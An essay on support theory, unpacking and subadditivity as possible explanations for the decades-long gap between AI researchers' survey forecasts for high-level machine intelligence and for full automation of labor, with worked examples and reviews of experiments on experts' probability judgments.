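# Support theory, unpacking and subadditivity as explanations for inconsistent AI forecasts

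## Researchers' conflicting dates for AI that can do every task and every job

Support theory is a psychological theory of how people judge probabilities. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so the same person can give different probabilities for two descriptions of one event. Listing the parts of a possibility, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to make people judge it more likely. People also tend to give the whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts separately, a pattern known as subadditivity.

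AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers four times when machines will outdo people at everything. Each time, their answers have differed by at least half a century depending on whether "everything" meant all tasks or all occupations. Nobody has established why. Support theory may explain some of the difference, but judging that hypothesis requires a close look at what AI Impacts asked and what the researchers answered.

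### Two milestones that look nearly the same

AI Impacts sent the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, two at first and six from 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method describes the questions as almost entirely identical from year to year. Before using them, the team had trial respondents take the survey while explaining aloud how they understood each question.

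High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", according to the definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025), which reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. The other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". The questionnaire explains that, for every occupation, it must be possible to build machines that do the work better than people and at a lower cost. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Both milestones are also universal, so one task or occupation that does not meet the definition is enough to keep the milestone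 from being reached.

The survey's definition of HLMI has "every" where *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, has "most". The review gives HLMI as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", yet lists the gap between the two milestones as a framing effect. Under the review's wording, a later date for doing all professions better than humans would make sense, because that is harder than doing most professions as well as a typical human.

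AI Impacts assigns survey respondents to questions at random, and no respondent dated both milestones. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups' answers should come from the questions rather than the people.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats chosen by a second random draw. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent uses the same format throughout. The format affects the answers. In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was twice as far off in the fixed-years format as in the fixed-probabilities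 format.

Three points are not a forecast for every year, so the analysts draw a curve through them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. Write F(t) for the probability on the curve that the milestone has arrived within t years. For a respondent with pairs (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the analysts pick the gamma curve that makes

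(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. Take somebody who answers 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, which were the median answers in 2023. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 years reaches those probabilities at about 5, 20 and 53 years (arithmetic), so the fit is close.

The next step is to average. For each future year the analysts take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities:

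F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published median date is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

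Adamczewski also found faults in the curves. Each has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot match all three points, and in roughly the worst 15% of cases it misses one of them badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points exactly, the average across respondents hardly changed.

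The averaging is more suspect, at least for FAOL. Individual FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near one. An average of around 50% for those years therefore combines two opposing groups, and few researchers think the odds are even. HLMI answers also vary widely, but Adamczewski found no such split in them.

### The dates in four surveys

The table gives the median dates. Those for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for that round come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's report on it. Waiting times are counted from the year of the survey.

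| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years (arithmetic) | Wait for HLMI / FAOL in years (arithmetic) | Ratio of waits (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 45 / 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 38 / 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 / 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 / 74 | 4.1 |

The reported HLMI and FAOL dates vary slightly, but by far less than the gap between the two. AI Impacts first reported the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, the figure Portfolio repeats, and later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 answers and got 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116.

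The gap between researchers' two dates has nearly halved since 2022, but judging by the ratio of the two waits, their forecasts have not become more consistent. Between 2022 and 2024 the wait for HLMI fell by 53% and the wait for FAOL by 48% (arithmetic), so the gap shrank because both waits shrank by about half. The ratio has certainly not fallen, though its slight rise means little, since moving the 2024 HLMI date by one year changes that round's ratio by about 0.2. Researchers in late 2024 still put full automation of labor about four times as far away as high-level machine intelligence.

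The gap is already present in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates for 2023, so curve-fitting doesn't explain it either. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of FAOL even within 50 years.

Most readers of the survey see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works citing the paper's 2024 preprint and found seven that reported either milestone. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. A claim such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore depends on using the HLMI wording, since the FAOL wording produced 2116.

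### The rule of probability that the answers break

Forecasts for different questions can have different dates without contradiction, but these dates conflict with a basic rule of probability: if reaching X guarantees reaching Y, then X cannot be more probable than Y by any date t, or P(X by t) ≤ P(Y by t). Every possible future in which X has happened by 2060 is also one in which Y has happened by then, and there may be other futures with Y but without X. The median date for Y therefore cannot be later than the median date for X.

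Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is naturally understood as a complex task, a bundle of tasks, or something closely tied to one. Machines that beat people at every task, known as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), would then beat them at every occupation, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than HLMI. The survey's forecasts put FAOL decades later. On the average curves in Adamczewski's rerun, HLMI has an 80% probability by 2110 and FAOL has 50%, although FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date.

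The rule that FAOL should come no later than HLMI has two serious qualifications. First, in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable, and someone who thinks a job is more than its tasks can consistently date FAOL later. Second, only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the rule strictly applies only if both forecasts assume this. Still, for either qualification to explain a gap this large, respondents would have to think that jobs involve much more than their tasks, or expect a great deal of disruption. Other proposed causes include differences in how people read the questions. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not claim to know what causes it.

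A second kind of inconsistency occurs when a single item gets a later date than the milestone that contains it. In the chart of 2023 survey dates that Grace and colleagues published, the occupation of AI researcher reaches its 50% point later than HLMI does. Human workers do AI research, so machines that are better than human workers at every task should be able to do it too. The same inconsistency appears in one of the survey's 39 specific tasks. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, against 24 years for HLMI.

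The mathematics example is the weaker of the two. Its margin is three years, and only about 250 people dated each task. The entailment is also less certain than it looks, because a machine could be better than every human mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved. On the other hand, the bar for tasks was in one respect lower than the bar for HLMI, because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, even if the machine cost more than a person. The entailment is clearer in the AI researcher example, but that example is not independent evidence, because the FAOL group also dated that occupation. Their late dates for that job and for all jobs may well have a common source.

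All these inconsistencies are between averages. No individual in the published comparison gives HLMI an earlier date than FAOL, because no individual dated both. But the averages are still evidence about individuals. Suppose every researcher, if asked both questions in these formats, would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year. The mean probability for FAOL would then also be at least as high as the mean for HLMI in every year. Because researchers were randomly assigned to the questions, each group's mean is an estimate of what the whole pool would have answered, and with groups of 774 and 1,714, sampling error cannot plausibly produce a 69-year reversal. So at least some researchers must be disposed to give inconsistent answers when asked the questions separately. They might not do so if both questions were on one page, where many would perhaps notice the conflict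 and adjust one of the dates.

### What the FAOL group answered first

The two groups also reached their final question differently. Respondents in the FAOL group first forecast when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and forecast a date for it too. The definition of full automation of labor and the question of when it would arrive came only after these five forecasts.

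The fifth forecast is unusual because it makes respondents search for the hardest case. To be consistent, they cannot then date FAOL earlier than the job they have just named. Grace and colleagues sorted the write-in answers by occupational category. Computer and mathematical jobs were mentioned most often, 91 times, followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Many of these AI researchers had therefore just been thinking about work close to their own and why it would be slow to be automated.

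The HLMI question had no such run-up, but its respondents may still have had particular tasks in mind. The survey also asked each respondent to date four of the 39 specific tasks. At about 250 answers per task, that works out to some 2,400 of the 2,778 respondents, which must include most of the HLMI group. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether those four tasks came before or after the HLMI question. If they came before, both groups had specific items fresh in mind, but the FAOL group's items were whole jobs, one of them picked for its difficulty. If they came after, only the FAOL group had considered a list of specific items just before dating "everything".

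## Support theory: how a description sets a judged probability

The FAOL group had already thought about five particular occupations when the survey asked them about all occupations. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994), is an attempt to explain why thinking about particular cases can change a judgment of the whole. It consists of one equation and one main assumption, and most of its predictions follow from these with a little algebra.

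### Probabilities that belong to descriptions

*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) gives the example of a presidential election in which the Democratic candidate is the incumbent. "The Democrat wins" and "the incumbent wins" describe the same event, so ordinary probability theory requires them to have the same probability. Support theory treats them as two hypotheses, its term for descriptions of events, which can have different probabilities.

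Each hypothesis A has a support, s(A), a positive number that represents how strong the evidence for A seems to a person. The evidence can be statistical, such as the homicide rate in a population, but often it is only an impression. For example, support for the hypothesis that Jim is an engineering student may depend on how well he fits the stereotype (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997, *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*). Support for the prediction of an oil spill off the east coast may depend on how easily similar accidents come to mind.

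The equation turns support into probability. Suppose a person takes it that exactly one of two hypotheses is true, the focal hypothesis A or the alternative B. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

With a support of 30 for A and 20 for B, the person judges A to be 60% likely. Supports of 3 and 2 give the same answer, because only the ratio matters. The equation can also be written in terms of odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

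P(A, B) / P(B, A) = s(A) / s(B)

### General categories and lists of their parts

A hypothesis can cover several possibilities without naming them. Tversky and Koehler call this an implicit disjunction, and their example, quoted by Narens in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, is "Ann majors in a natural science." "Ann majors in a biological science or a physical science" is an explicit disjunction, because it lists the parts. Going from the first sentence to the second is called unpacking. Both sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances.

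The theory's main assumption is about what unpacking does to support. Let A be the general category, and let B and C be parts that don't overlap and together cover the same ground as A. In the 1994 version,

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) = s(B) + s(C)

The inequality means that a list has at least as much support as the general phrase it replaces. The equality means that the support for a list is the sum of the supports for its parts.

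Suppose that Ann must be majoring in either a natural science or one of the humanities, and that a student guessing her subject gives "a natural science" and "one of the humanities" a support of 30 each. Suppose the same student would give "a biological science" and "a physical science" a support of 20 each. The list "a biological science or a physical science" then has a support of 40.

- **Unpacking the focal hypothesis raises its probability.** Natural science goes from 30/60, or 50%, to 40/70, or 57%. This holds for any numbers, because x / (x + d) grows as x grows when d is fixed.
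- **Unpacking the alternative lowers the focal probability.** If the question is about the humanities, listing the sciences takes the answer from 30/60 down to 30/70, or 43%.
- **Two complementary hypotheses still sum to one.** The student's 57% for the listed sciences and 43% for the humanities make 100%. In general P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1, because both fractions have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it.

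So the same list can raise or lower a forecast, depending on which side of the question it unpacks. Anyone applying the theory to AI forecasts has to identify that side first. The third consequence, binary complementarity, usually holds in experiments, though Brenner and Koehler cite several studies with contrary results.

### Parts judged one at a time

With three or more possibilities, the theory predicts totals above 100%. Take a film prize with five nominees. Someone who judges the chances of film A compares it with "some other film wins", a general phrase that covers four films and names none of them. Psychologists call this catch-all the residual. Koehler and colleagues write its support as a fraction w of what its parts would have if people considered each of them separately:

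s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D) + s(E)), where w is between 0 and 1

If w is 1, packing a film's rivals together doesn't reduce their support, and the five probabilities add up to 100%. If w is below 1, packing reduces the rivals' support, which raises each film's judged probability. With n films of equal support and the same w for each residual, every film gets a probability of 1 / (1 + w(n − 1)). When w is 0.5, each of five films gets 33% instead of 20%, for a total of 167%, and ten films would total 182%. With only two films, the residual is a single film, so nothing is packed and the total is 100%.

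The excess seems to come from packing the alternatives together, rather than from a bias towards whatever the question asks about. As Brenner and Koehler point out, that bias should also appear when one film is judged against only one other, but there the two judgments typically add up to 100%.

Tversky and Koehler illustrated the general pattern with causes of death in the United States. One group of participants put the probability of death from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22%, and from other natural causes at 33%. These three categories cover all natural causes, and their probabilities sum to 73%. Another group, asked about natural causes as a whole, put the probability at 58%.

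Call natural causes N, unnatural causes U, and the three parts C (cancer), H (heart attack) and O (other natural causes). For the group that judged the whole,

P(N, U) = s(N) / (s(N) + s(U)) = 58%

Somebody judging cancer compares it with every other cause of death, all packed together. By the main assumption, the support for that residual is at most s(H) + s(O) + s(U). The probability of cancer is therefore at least

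s(C) / (s(C) + s(H) + s(O) + s(U))

The same reasoning applies to heart attacks and to other natural causes. Adding the three gives a total of at least

(s(C) + s(H) + s(O)) / (s(C) + s(H) + s(O) + s(U))

This in turn is at least P(N, U), because the three parts together have at least as much support as N. So the judged probabilities of the parts cannot sum to less than P(N, U), and they sum to more if people discount either the phrase "natural causes" or the residuals.

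We can't tell from the percentages whether people discounted the phrase "natural causes", the residuals, or both. If they discounted only the phrase, the parts have 73/27, or 2.7, times the support of unnatural causes, while the phrase has 58/42, or 1.4 times, so packing removed about half the support for natural causes. If they discounted only the residuals, a loss of about a quarter from each would produce the same answers (my calculation). Many mixtures of the two would fit too. The inconsistency also doesn't show whether 58% or 73% is closer to the true share of deaths.

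In a more controlled test, Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff to guess the majors of imaginary students at a large university in the Midwest. Each student was definitely majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and the only clue was one course they had taken. Participants judged all 16 combinations of four courses and four majors, one at a time. The researchers mixed up the courses and used different first names so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to make each set of four judgments add up to 100%. They did remind participants that giving one major 35% meant giving the others a total of 65%, but only 7 of the 115 had totals of 100% or less.

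Classical probability requires the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes to total exactly 100%. Some psychologists and philosophers had already proposed looser systems for representing belief, but these don't allow for totals above 100% either. The best known, Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, implies totals of 100% or less. Physicians, like students, gave totals above 100% when Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested support theory's assumption in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*.

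### Two effects where the first version had one

In the 1994 version, a list has exactly the support of its parts added together. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky found cases in which it has less, and in 1997 they replaced the equality with a second inequality:

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

The first step, from the general phrase to the list, is called implicit subadditivity. The second step, from the list judged as a whole to its parts judged separately, is called explicit subadditivity. All the extra support had to come from the first step under the 1994 assumption, but it can come from either step under the revised one.

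One of their examples compares homicide with accidental death. One group gave "homicide" a lower probability than another group gave "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although every homicide is one or the other. This difference measures only the first step, since both groups made a single judgment about the whole. Measuring the second step requires further groups to judge homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger separately, each against accidental death.

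Because the alternative stays fixed, changes in the odds reflect changes in support. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people give homicide a 20% chance against accidental death, the two-part list 25%, and each part on its own 20%. The odds are then 0.25 for homicide, 0.33 for the list, and 0.25 for each part, so the parts' odds add up to 0.5. Listing the parts adds 0.08 to the odds, and judging them separately adds another 0.17. Under the 1994 assumption, the parts' odds would add up to only 0.33, so each part would get about 14% instead of 20%.

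The causes-of-death experiment had no middle condition, in which participants would have judged "cancer, a heart attack or another natural cause" as one item. The difference between 58% and 73% therefore combines the effect of listing the causes with the effect of judging them separately.

This matters for the AI surveys because each respondent gives a single FAOL forecast after considering some occupations, rather than adding up separate forecasts for them. If support theory explains the late dates, it must do so mainly through the listed occupations' effect on that single forecast, which is closer to the first step. According to Narens, however, the evidence for the first step is much weaker than the evidence for the second, or for the two combined. By contrast, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a travel study, describes the unpacking effect as robust, and its participants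 estimated higher carbon dioxide emissions when the description was unpacked. In other experiments, which need separate examination, listing had no effect or the opposite effect, so it is unsafe to treat the 15-point difference in the death example as typical.

### Memory, salience and other reasons for the effect

Koehler and colleagues offer two reasons why a list might add support. The first is memory, since a general phrase brings only some of its possibilities to mind and a list supplies the ones people would have overlooked. The second is salience, or how much a possibility stands out. People may know about a possibility but give it little weight until the question mentions it.

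Brenner and Koehler illustrate unpacking with the statement that Joe will fly to Miami this year, which they expand into flying there for business or for pleasure. Almost everyone knows that people travel for work, but someone who hears "Miami" and pictures a holiday may never ask whether Joe has clients there. For that person, the expanded description adds weight to a possibility they already knew about.

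Salience is also a more likely explanation than memory for the results of the experiment with college majors. The instructions named all four majors, so participants were unlikely to forget that sociology was an option. They still behaved as though "not economics" contained less than political science, psychology and sociology together. The memory explanation seems better suited to large, open categories such as natural causes of death, which few people could list in full.

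In the same paper, a separate group of 46 students rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each course related to each major and to the social sciences as a whole. French literature got 3.36 for the social sciences as a whole. Its average over the four majors was 2.8 (arithmetic), and its highest rating was 3.50, for sociology. Koehler and colleagues suggest that people judged the packed category by thinking of the best-matching major and rating that one. The ratings for modern physics follow the same pattern, but those for statistics don't: its overall rating of 7.31 is close to its average and well below its maximum of 8.73. The result was incidental to the experiment and concerns relatedness rather than probability, but it fits the researchers' broader view that people form one summary impression of a category and do not add up its members.

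A different explanation is that people treat the question as a hint. If a researcher mentions heart attacks, people may infer that heart attacks are common. Tversky and Koehler tested this by having people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit obviously contained no information about families, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. This is good evidence that hints don't fully explain excess totals. It is weaker evidence about lists within a single question, because each person judged only one number of children.

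Excess totals can also arise without any special role for memory or salience. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a 2023 paper, builds on a model in which people estimate a probability by drawing a small number of mental samples, N, and counting how many fit the hypothesis. Because small samples are unreliable, people then pull the result towards 50%. If p is the probability from which they sample, their average estimate is

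(N × p + α) / (N + 2α)

where α sets the strength of the pull. Each separate judgment gets its own share of the upward push, α / (N + 2α). For M parts of a larger whole, the sum of the parts therefore exceeds the estimate for the whole by

(M − 1) × α / (N + 2α)

The judged probabilities of the three causes of death add up to 15 percentage points more than the judged probability of the whole. The formula gives the same excess when α = 1 and N is about 11 samples. When M hypotheses together cover every possibility, their total exceeds 100% by (M − 2) × α / (N + 2α). With two hypotheses the excess is zero, so the model also produces binary complementarity.

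The sampling model and support theory make different predictions when a single question lists the parts of an event. The sampling formula doesn't depend on how the question describes the whole, so "natural causes" and a list of natural causes should get the same answer unless the list changes which cases people sample. In support theory, the list itself can add support. Excess totals, however large, therefore don't distinguish the two accounts. To distinguish them, researchers have to compare single judgments of the same event under a packed and an unpacked description. This comparison also bears most directly on HLMI and FAOL.

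### Where the support values come from

Support theory has no formula for calculating support, s(A), from the wording of a question. Researchers can work backwards from people's probability judgments, but then the support values only restate the judgments they are supposed to explain. Researchers can also ask people directly how strongly the evidence favors a team's victory, or ask about something that probably determines the answer, such as how strong the team is this season. Koehler and colleagues caution that people may not distinguish support from probability when answering the first question, and may not have based their probability on the quantity in the second.

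The size of the discount is open as well. If every residual can have its own w, the theory predicts only that the total will be at least 100%. To get something sharper, Koehler and colleagues proposed that people discount the residual more when the focal hypothesis is strong:

w = 1 − b × s(A), with b greater than 0

The idea is that someone with good evidence for psychology has little reason to consider the other majors one by one. If four majors have equal support s, each gets a probability of 1 / (4 − 3bs), so the total is 4 / (4 − 3bs). When b × s is 0.2, the total is 118%. If better evidence triples the support for every major, the total rises to 182%, even though the majors still have equal support. With a constant w, the total would not change.

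Koehler and colleagues call this prediction the enhancement effect, and they used the 46 students' ratings to test it. Statistics got ratings between 6.2 and 8.7 for its relation to the four majors, while modern physics got ratings between 1.6 and 2.5. As predicted, courses with high ratings produced higher totals than courses with low ratings. In another of their experiments, people judged the guilt of five murder suspects, and the total rose when they learned more that incriminated all five. These are real tests because the support ratings were separate from the probability judgments. But Brenner and Koehler say that such rules about discounting do not follow from the core of the theory. They compare the rules to the shape of the utility curve in economics, which researchers have to find by experiment.

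For dated AI milestones, the main assumption therefore implies at most the direction of the effect, not whether listing occupations should delay a median date by two years or by fifty. Predicting the size would require independent ratings of the evidence for and against reaching each milestone by particular years, and an estimate of how much people discount the packed descriptions. Experiments on the probability of single cases are the better source for that estimate. Tversky and Koehler found more subadditivity when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, such as how many people in a group die of a given cause, and the arrival of HLMI is a single event with no group to count.

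## Evidence that listing possibilities changes experts' judgments

Most of the judgments described so far came from students, but AI Impacts surveys specialists. They may already have the parts of a general category in mind, in which case a list would add nothing. Psychologists have tested this on car mechanics, physicians, sports fans, options traders and scholars of world politics. Listing possibilities changed judgments in all five groups, although expertise seems to shrink the effect.

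The studies report their results in different forms, but an odds multiplier makes them comparable. This is the odds people give one side of a question when its parts are listed, divided by the odds they give it when the parts aren't listed. For natural causes in the causes-of-death experiment, the multiplier is 2.0 (arithmetic). A multiplier of 2.5 would turn 10% into 22%, 50% into 71%, and 90% into 96%.

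### Mechanics and a car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven main branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

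Other participants saw a pruned tree with three of the branches missing. The missing causes still exist, so their cases should have moved to "all other problems", but most did not. When the researchers removed the starting system, ignition and vandalism, students put 14% of cases under "all other problems". Students with the full tree had put 47% under those three branches and "all other problems" combined. When the researchers instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, students put 23% under "all other problems", compared with 61% for the same categories on the full tree. The odds were 5.4 and 5.3 times higher with the full tree (calculated).

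Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, but a smaller one. They had worked for 15 years on average, according to Tversky and Koehler, who cite the study as evidence for support theory. The mechanics gave the catch-all 22% on the pruned tree and 44% when it was broken into specific causes. That multiplies the odds by 2.8, about half the students' figure. Leaving the ignition branch off the diagram made the mechanics underrate ignition failure, even though anyone with that much experience knows that ignition systems fail.

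Later studies found the same failure with pruned trees. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for it: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Under availability, people don't think of the missing causes, while credibility concerns how much they trust the tree they are shown. Under ambiguity, people remember a missing cause but may assign it to a remaining branch. For example, a flat battery and a dead starter motor look much alike to a driver. Ambiguity matters most for interpreting the numbers. To the extent that people reassign causes this way, a low figure for "all other problems" reflects a different way of sorting the cases, and the multipliers overstate how much probability people overlooked.

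*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also compared experts with laypeople, and its results are consistent with the mechanics' results. People who knew more about the subject still moved too little probability to the catch-all, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

The fault-tree study also provides some evidence against using unpacking to explain the AI dates. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, while presenting one branch as two increased its perceived importance. Adding detail resembles listing the parts within a single judgment, and splitting a branch resembles judging the parts separately. Since each FAOL forecast is a single judgment, the small effect is more relevant. The large multipliers from pruned trees come from comparing one packed branch with several separately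 judged ones.

### Physicians judging diagnoses and survival

Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 house officers (doctors in hospital training) at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them, chosen at random, divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities, so the multiplier on the odds is 2.2.

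Most of the extra probability came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. Ectopic pregnancy fell only from 19% to 15% (calculated). If the longer list had only added support to the residual, both diagnoses should have fallen by the same proportion, so support theory in its simplest form doesn't fully explain the answers. The experts may also have leaned towards giving each option an equal probability, which would be 33% with three options and 17% with six.

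In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack. Each judged one of four possible outcomes:

- dying during the admission (average answer 14%)
- surviving the admission but dying within a year (26%)
- living for more than one year but less than ten (55%)
- surviving for more than ten years (69%)

The four averages add up to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take being asked about one outcome as a hint that it was likely. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies reported in the medical literature.

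Nobody in this experiment judged the alternatives when they were listed, but the effect of listing them can be estimated from the totals. If each packed residual kept the same fraction of the support its parts would have had separately, the four averages imply a fraction of 0.41, so listing the alternatives would multiply the odds in their favor by about 2.4. Scaling the averages to the two ends of the confidence interval gives multipliers of roughly 1.6 and 3.9 (arithmetic).

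The experiment is unusually close to a dated forecast because the four outcomes divide up a stretch of time. The first three answers add up to a 95% chance that the patient dies within ten years, with the median date of death between one and ten years away. The fourth answer implies only a 31% chance of death within ten years, which puts the median beyond that point. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to attention, saying that each question made one interval more prominent than the others. Forgetting can't be the cause, because every physician knows that a patient might live another five years.

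The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. The researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance of surviving the hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

Their last experiment comes closest to testing a list within a single question. It gave 148 medical students one of two versions of a case about a patient with lupus, fever and a headache. The short version noted that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The long version named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. Of the students who read the short version, 20% thought a CT scan of the head was warranted, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. The long version therefore multiplied the odds by 1.9, though for a treatment decision rather than a probability judgment. The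 evidence is weak. Recalculating with about 74 students per group and a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the published value of below 0.05 probably comes from a one-sided test. Students may also have taken the mention of a brain infection as a hint from whoever wrote the case.

### Basketball fans and options traders

Basketball fans see their predictions succeed or fail far more often than most forecasters do. In *Strength of Evidence, Judged Probability, and Choice Under Uncertainty* (1999), the psychologist Craig Fox asked 50 fans to judge the chances that the National Basketball Association champion would be each of eight teams, would come from each of the teams' four divisions, and would come from each of their two conferences. Only one team could win, so each set of probabilities should have totaled 100%. The totals were 99% for the conferences, 144% for the divisions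 and 240% for the teams.

The excess was larger for finer categories, as support theory predicts. Each conference had four of the eight teams, so the average combined probability for a conference's teams works out to 120%. If all the rivals were equally strong, the totals would imply a multiplier of 3.0 for a list of seven rival teams and 1.7 for a list of three rival divisions. These figures are rough because the teams were not equally strong.

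The fans also rated the strength of each team, and those ratings predicted their probability judgments fairly well. When they priced bets on the winner, their choices fitted the same pattern, so the excess also occurs when money is involved.

Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, had professional options traders price two kinds of bets. The traders priced bets with known chances, as in a lottery, at their expected value, the average amount a bet would pay out. When they priced bets on future stock prices, they departed from the standard theory of rational choice. Fox and colleagues attribute this to subadditive probability judgments.

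Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because traders handled probabilities correctly in bets where someone else supplied them and went wrong in bets where they had to form their own. Tversky and Koehler describe interviews with 32 traders at the Pacific Stock Exchange, who judged the chances that Microsoft shares would close within various price ranges. These traders worked with Microsoft options every day, yet their probabilities were also subadditive, although those for pairs of complementary outcomes still totaled about 100%.

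### Specialists on world politics

Forecasts about AI are more like forecasts about wars and the breakup of states than like judgments about whether a car has a flat battery. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring the predictions of political experts, ran several experiments in which specialists worked through lists of scenarios about the past or the future.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. One experiment concerned the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended peacefully. Experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and the more violent alternatives had been at successive points in the crisis. At any point, the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Some experts first broke the violent endings into smaller groups, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean or spreading beyond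 it, and conventional or nuclear war. Unpacking the violent endings raised their judged probability. A similar experiment asked about the rise of the West and how world history might have gone differently.

These totals can exceed 100% even though each question has only two sides. Suppose an expert's support is 60 for peace and 40 for "a more violent ending", and listing the kinds of violence raises the 40 to 80. The expert gives peace 60/100, or 60%, when the alternative is packed, and violence 80/140, or 57%, when it is unpacked. Those add up to 117%. Support theory's rule that two complementary hypotheses total 100% applies only if both questions describe them in the same way. (The figures are invented.)

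Effort seems to matter too. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that the more effort experts put into exploring alternative histories, the greater the risk that they give too much probability to too many of them. Most of the other experiments only showed participants a list, although the FAOL group's search for an especially hard occupation was closer to the historians' exercise.

Unlike forecasters, the experts already knew how the crisis had ended, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Experts who first judged nuclear war nearly impossible may have been too confident, and imagining how it could have started may have made their judgments more accurate. A higher probability for violence is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but a total above 100% is, because the probabilities can't all be right.

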